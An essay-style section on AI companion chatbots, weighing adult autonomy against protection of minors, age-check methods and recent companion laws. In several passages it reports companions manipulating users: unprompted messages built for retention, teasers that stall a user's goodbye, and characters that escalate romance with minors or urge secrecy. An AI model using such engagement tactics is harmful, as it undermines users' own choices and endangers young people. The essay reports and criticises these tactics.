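Intimacy is harder because people seldom choose it at a particular moment. Someone who began by asking a chatbot for cookie recipes may find a year later that she has told no one else about her divorce. Nobody asked her whether she wanted that, and if asked now, she may well say yes.

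The workshop came closer to agreement that companions should help people practise human connection and should not replace it. That aim suits shy students, but it assumes a view of the good life that some adults have considered and rejected. A company can reasonably design for practice by default. It would need a stronger reason to refuse an adult who asks for something else.

### The adult mode that never came

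In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to allow verified adults mature content in ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported in September that the project had no launch date after repeated delays and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. The article says OpenAI was still studying the idea, so the company may still revive the plan.

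This may be a way to protect children rather than a company overruling adults for their own good, because the plan depended on telling adults from children. If ChatGPT refuses a 40-year-old because it might be talking to a 14-year-old, the refusal is meant to protect the 14-year-old, much as a shop asks a grown woman for identification before selling her wine. Whether that is fair depends on how many adults are refused, how much they lose, and whether a better age check could prevent it.

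OpenAI also has no duty to write erotica, and adults who want it can use other services. But those services may have weaker safeguards, including on matters unrelated to sex.

### Is the choice the user's own?

On a more ambitious argument for protection, overriding an attached user's choice may not be paternalistic. A company wants people to keep talking, so it builds a companion that makes them want to, and their wish to stay is partly the company's product. If so, a rule that frustrates that wish doesn't override their own choice.

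The first step is plausible for at least some companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites leaked documents in which Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention." Knox and colleagues propose the untested hypothesis that optimising a companion for something other than the user's good reduces the user's autonomy.

The last step is too broad, though. Parents, friends, teachers and advertisers shape nearly everything people want, so if outside influence made a choice someone else's, hardly anyone would have chosen their career or spouse. The argument could also let regulators dismiss any objection from users. If a woman objects to losing her companion, a regulator could attribute her objection to the companion's influence, whatever reasons she gives.

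A narrower version of the argument still holds. Some influence bypasses a person's judgement. One sign of this is that the influence weakens once she learns how it works, as it did for people who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions in the British experiment. Another is that she would reject it on reflection. The law already makes similar distinctions. California's newest companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a "dark pattern" as a design with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice." The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

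Suppose Ines decides on Saturday afternoon to be in bed by midnight. At midnight she says goodnight, but Theo, her AI companion, says he has one more thing to tell her, and she stays until one. If Theo was halfway through a good story, she changed her mind for a reason she would probably stand by. If the software sends a teaser whenever it detects a goodbye, she might be annoyed to find out. Removing that trigger would give the decision back to her, while banning Theo after midnight would take it away unless she had asked for the ban that afternoon.

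The farewell experiments show that a tactic can delay a user's departure, but not that someone who has kept a companion for two years didn't choose to keep it. If the problem is the company's influence, it makes sense to remove that influence first and then see what people choose. Many attached users would probably stay, and overruling them would then be harder to justify.

### Children, and who is leading

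Nearly everyone accepts that adults may sometimes decide for children, but people disagree about when. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 253 Character.AI chats from 11 people aged 13 to 21 and chose eight excerpts. After five pilot interviews, they asked eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology to read four excerpts each.

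The adults judged risk partly by who was leading. They worried more when the AI started, escalated or dominated a romantic exchange than when it followed what the young person seemed to want. One thought the AI was steering the reply when it described the young person's face turning red. Others objected to a character that turned light conversation sexual or said "Don't tell anyone."

Twelve participants considered romantic role-play acceptable for minors under some conditions, such as suitable content and a character of similar age. Six rejected it for anyone under 18. Participants strongly agreed that explicit sexual content was wrong for all minors.

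Asking who leads is a useful test because software can partly check it, for example by recording whether the user or the AI first mentioned a kiss. But the test can mislead, since a teenager may pick a bossy character because she wants it to lead, and a boy who steers a conversation towards self-harm needs help even though the AI only followed. The study also interviewed only parents and experts, who had to infer the young people's wishes from the text.

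Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirting as high risk, while experts looked for repetition over weeks. Parents favoured notifications and summaries of risky conversations, and experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis. The experts' approach leaves a teenager more privacy and is better at noticing dependence, which builds up slowly. But parents can't be expected to wait for a pattern when their child has mentioned suicide once.

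### What an age check costs

To apply any rule for minors, a company must know which users are minors, and every way of finding out has a drawback. Asking for a birth date at sign-up is simple, but users can easily enter a false one. An identity document is harder to fake, but it can link a user's legal name to conversations they chose to have with a chatbot because nobody they knew would hear them. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company holding such conversations may later try to sell them.

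Software can instead estimate age from how someone writes and behaves. This requires nothing from most users, but it misclassifies some minors as adults and some adults as minors. Suppose such software checked Character.AI's roughly 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and correctly identified 90% of the minors but wrongly classified 5% of the adults as minors. It would miss 210,000 minors and put 945,000 adults in the children's version, where they would make up a third of users. Those adults would then have to prove their age or accept a companion that might not remember them.

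Linthicum and colleagues prefer age checks on the device to separate checks by every app, but acknowledge that no trusted third-party system yet exists to do this at scale. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag" that parents could switch on when they set up a phone. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would collect no extra personal data. The flag would not protect a teenager whose parents never switch it on, or who has access to an old phone without it.

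LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York instead requires companies to offer several methods of checking age, at least one of which doesn't rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. This limits the loss of privacy as long as companies do delete the data.

### What the laws change in a conversation

California and New York each passed a companion law in 2025 and a stricter one for minors in 2026. The stricter laws have not yet taken effect.

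| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires in the conversation | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law, in force | All users | Notices that the companion isn't human, and a crisis referral after suicidal remarks | Fluidity, briefly |
| California's SB 243, in force | All users, with more for known minors | A notice if users could mistake it for a human, and crisis referrals; for minors, a break reminder every three hours and no sexually explicit material | Fluidity, mostly for minors |
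| New York's S9051B, from 1 January 2027 | Minors, and users whose age the company hasn't checked | No posing as human, implied relationship, personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery | The companion's persona and initiative |
| California's SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | Minors, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | No simulated romance or claimed emotion; by default, no lasting memory or push notifications, one hour per session and two hours a day | Fluidity between sessions, initiative, and the young person's control |

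For adults whose age the company has checked, these laws require little more than notices and crisis referrals. So far, companies have restricted adults' companions much more than these states have.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the definition of a companion in New York's 2025 law refers to keeping a user's history and starting conversations unprompted, whereas California's definition depends on whether the chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. Oddly, New York thus used memory and initiative, two of the things users value most, to define which products it regulates.

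Its new law restricts the companion's apparent will more directly. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the law prohibits, among other outputs for minors, those "framed as the AI's personal opinions". Theo could not tell a 16-year-old that he finds her favourite film dreadful, although he could presumably tell her what critics disliked about it. This would make a companion less like a person, as the legislature intended, but it could also remove some of the disagreement that makes praise informative.

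The law also covers much more than companions. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition that includes any generative AI system giving "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) objected in May that a draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The legislature later amended the bill, but a company that finds the list too hard to follow could still shut minors out.

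California's SB 1119 limits how a chatbot builds a relationship with a child, but doesn't restrict opinions. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Turning off memory removes much of the shared past that makes a companion hard to replace and the continuity that makes it enjoyable. The rules are looser for users aged 16 and 17, who may reopen an old conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

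Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults, so a 17-year-old who hides a companion from hostile parents has to keep the default settings. The crisis rules are more flexible. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the signed text lets a company connect the young person directly to a helpline instead, and forbids an alert that would risk serious harm to the child.

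The text also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours, without setting a date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so those rules would apparently lapse six months before their replacements begin.

Members of Congress have proposed bills on AI companions, but none has become law. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and, as K-12 Dive reports, require every chatbot user to verify their age. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a milder bill that would require family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and memory that parents could adjust. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would fix one product design in law. That concern is fair, since nobody has compared most of these designs.

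China's internet regulator proposed more protection for adults in its draft rules on humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. The rules would require companies to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and forbid them to obstruct a user who wants to leave. The ban on obstruction would protect the user's control without changing what the companion can say in the rest of the conversation.

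### Parents, courts or legislators

Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and government time limits. It argues that legislators are copying policies that failed on social media. It wants parents to set the limits, since families differ, and the law to address specific dangers such as conversations about suicide.

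Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care requiring companies to guard against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would test their products for these harms and publish the results, and injured families would have a clearer way to sue. The group argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to the chatbots with the fewest safeguards.

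Parental controls work best for children whose parents are attentive, and those children may be the least at risk. A duty of care would also protect other children, and it would let companies choose the protections that disturb conversation least. But a duty to take "reasonable" care is vague, and a company worried about lawsuits might restrict everything a court could conceivably blame it for. Adults would then lose features because of a law about children. It would be sensible to combine the two approaches, so that companies have a duty to test for severe harms and parents decide milder matters, such as whether to allow an extra half hour of use.

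The evidence bearing on both proposals is thin. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reviewed the research and found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm in the general population. It still recommended legislation, arguing that some users have suffered extreme harm, that companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own, and that waiting for proof went badly with social media. It also wants laws to target design features rather than content, let users choose among privacy-respecting options, and include a review of whether they worked.

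This is a good argument for rules that take little from users, such as a ban on guilt-inducing farewells or a duty to publish test results. The argument is weaker for rules that take away something people value, because users will have lost it for nothing if the rules turn out to be useless. New York's ban on personal opinions is one such rule, and California's list has no equivalent. Between January and July 2027, when only New York's new law will be in force, researchers could compare teenagers in the two states to see whether companions without opinions leave them better off.
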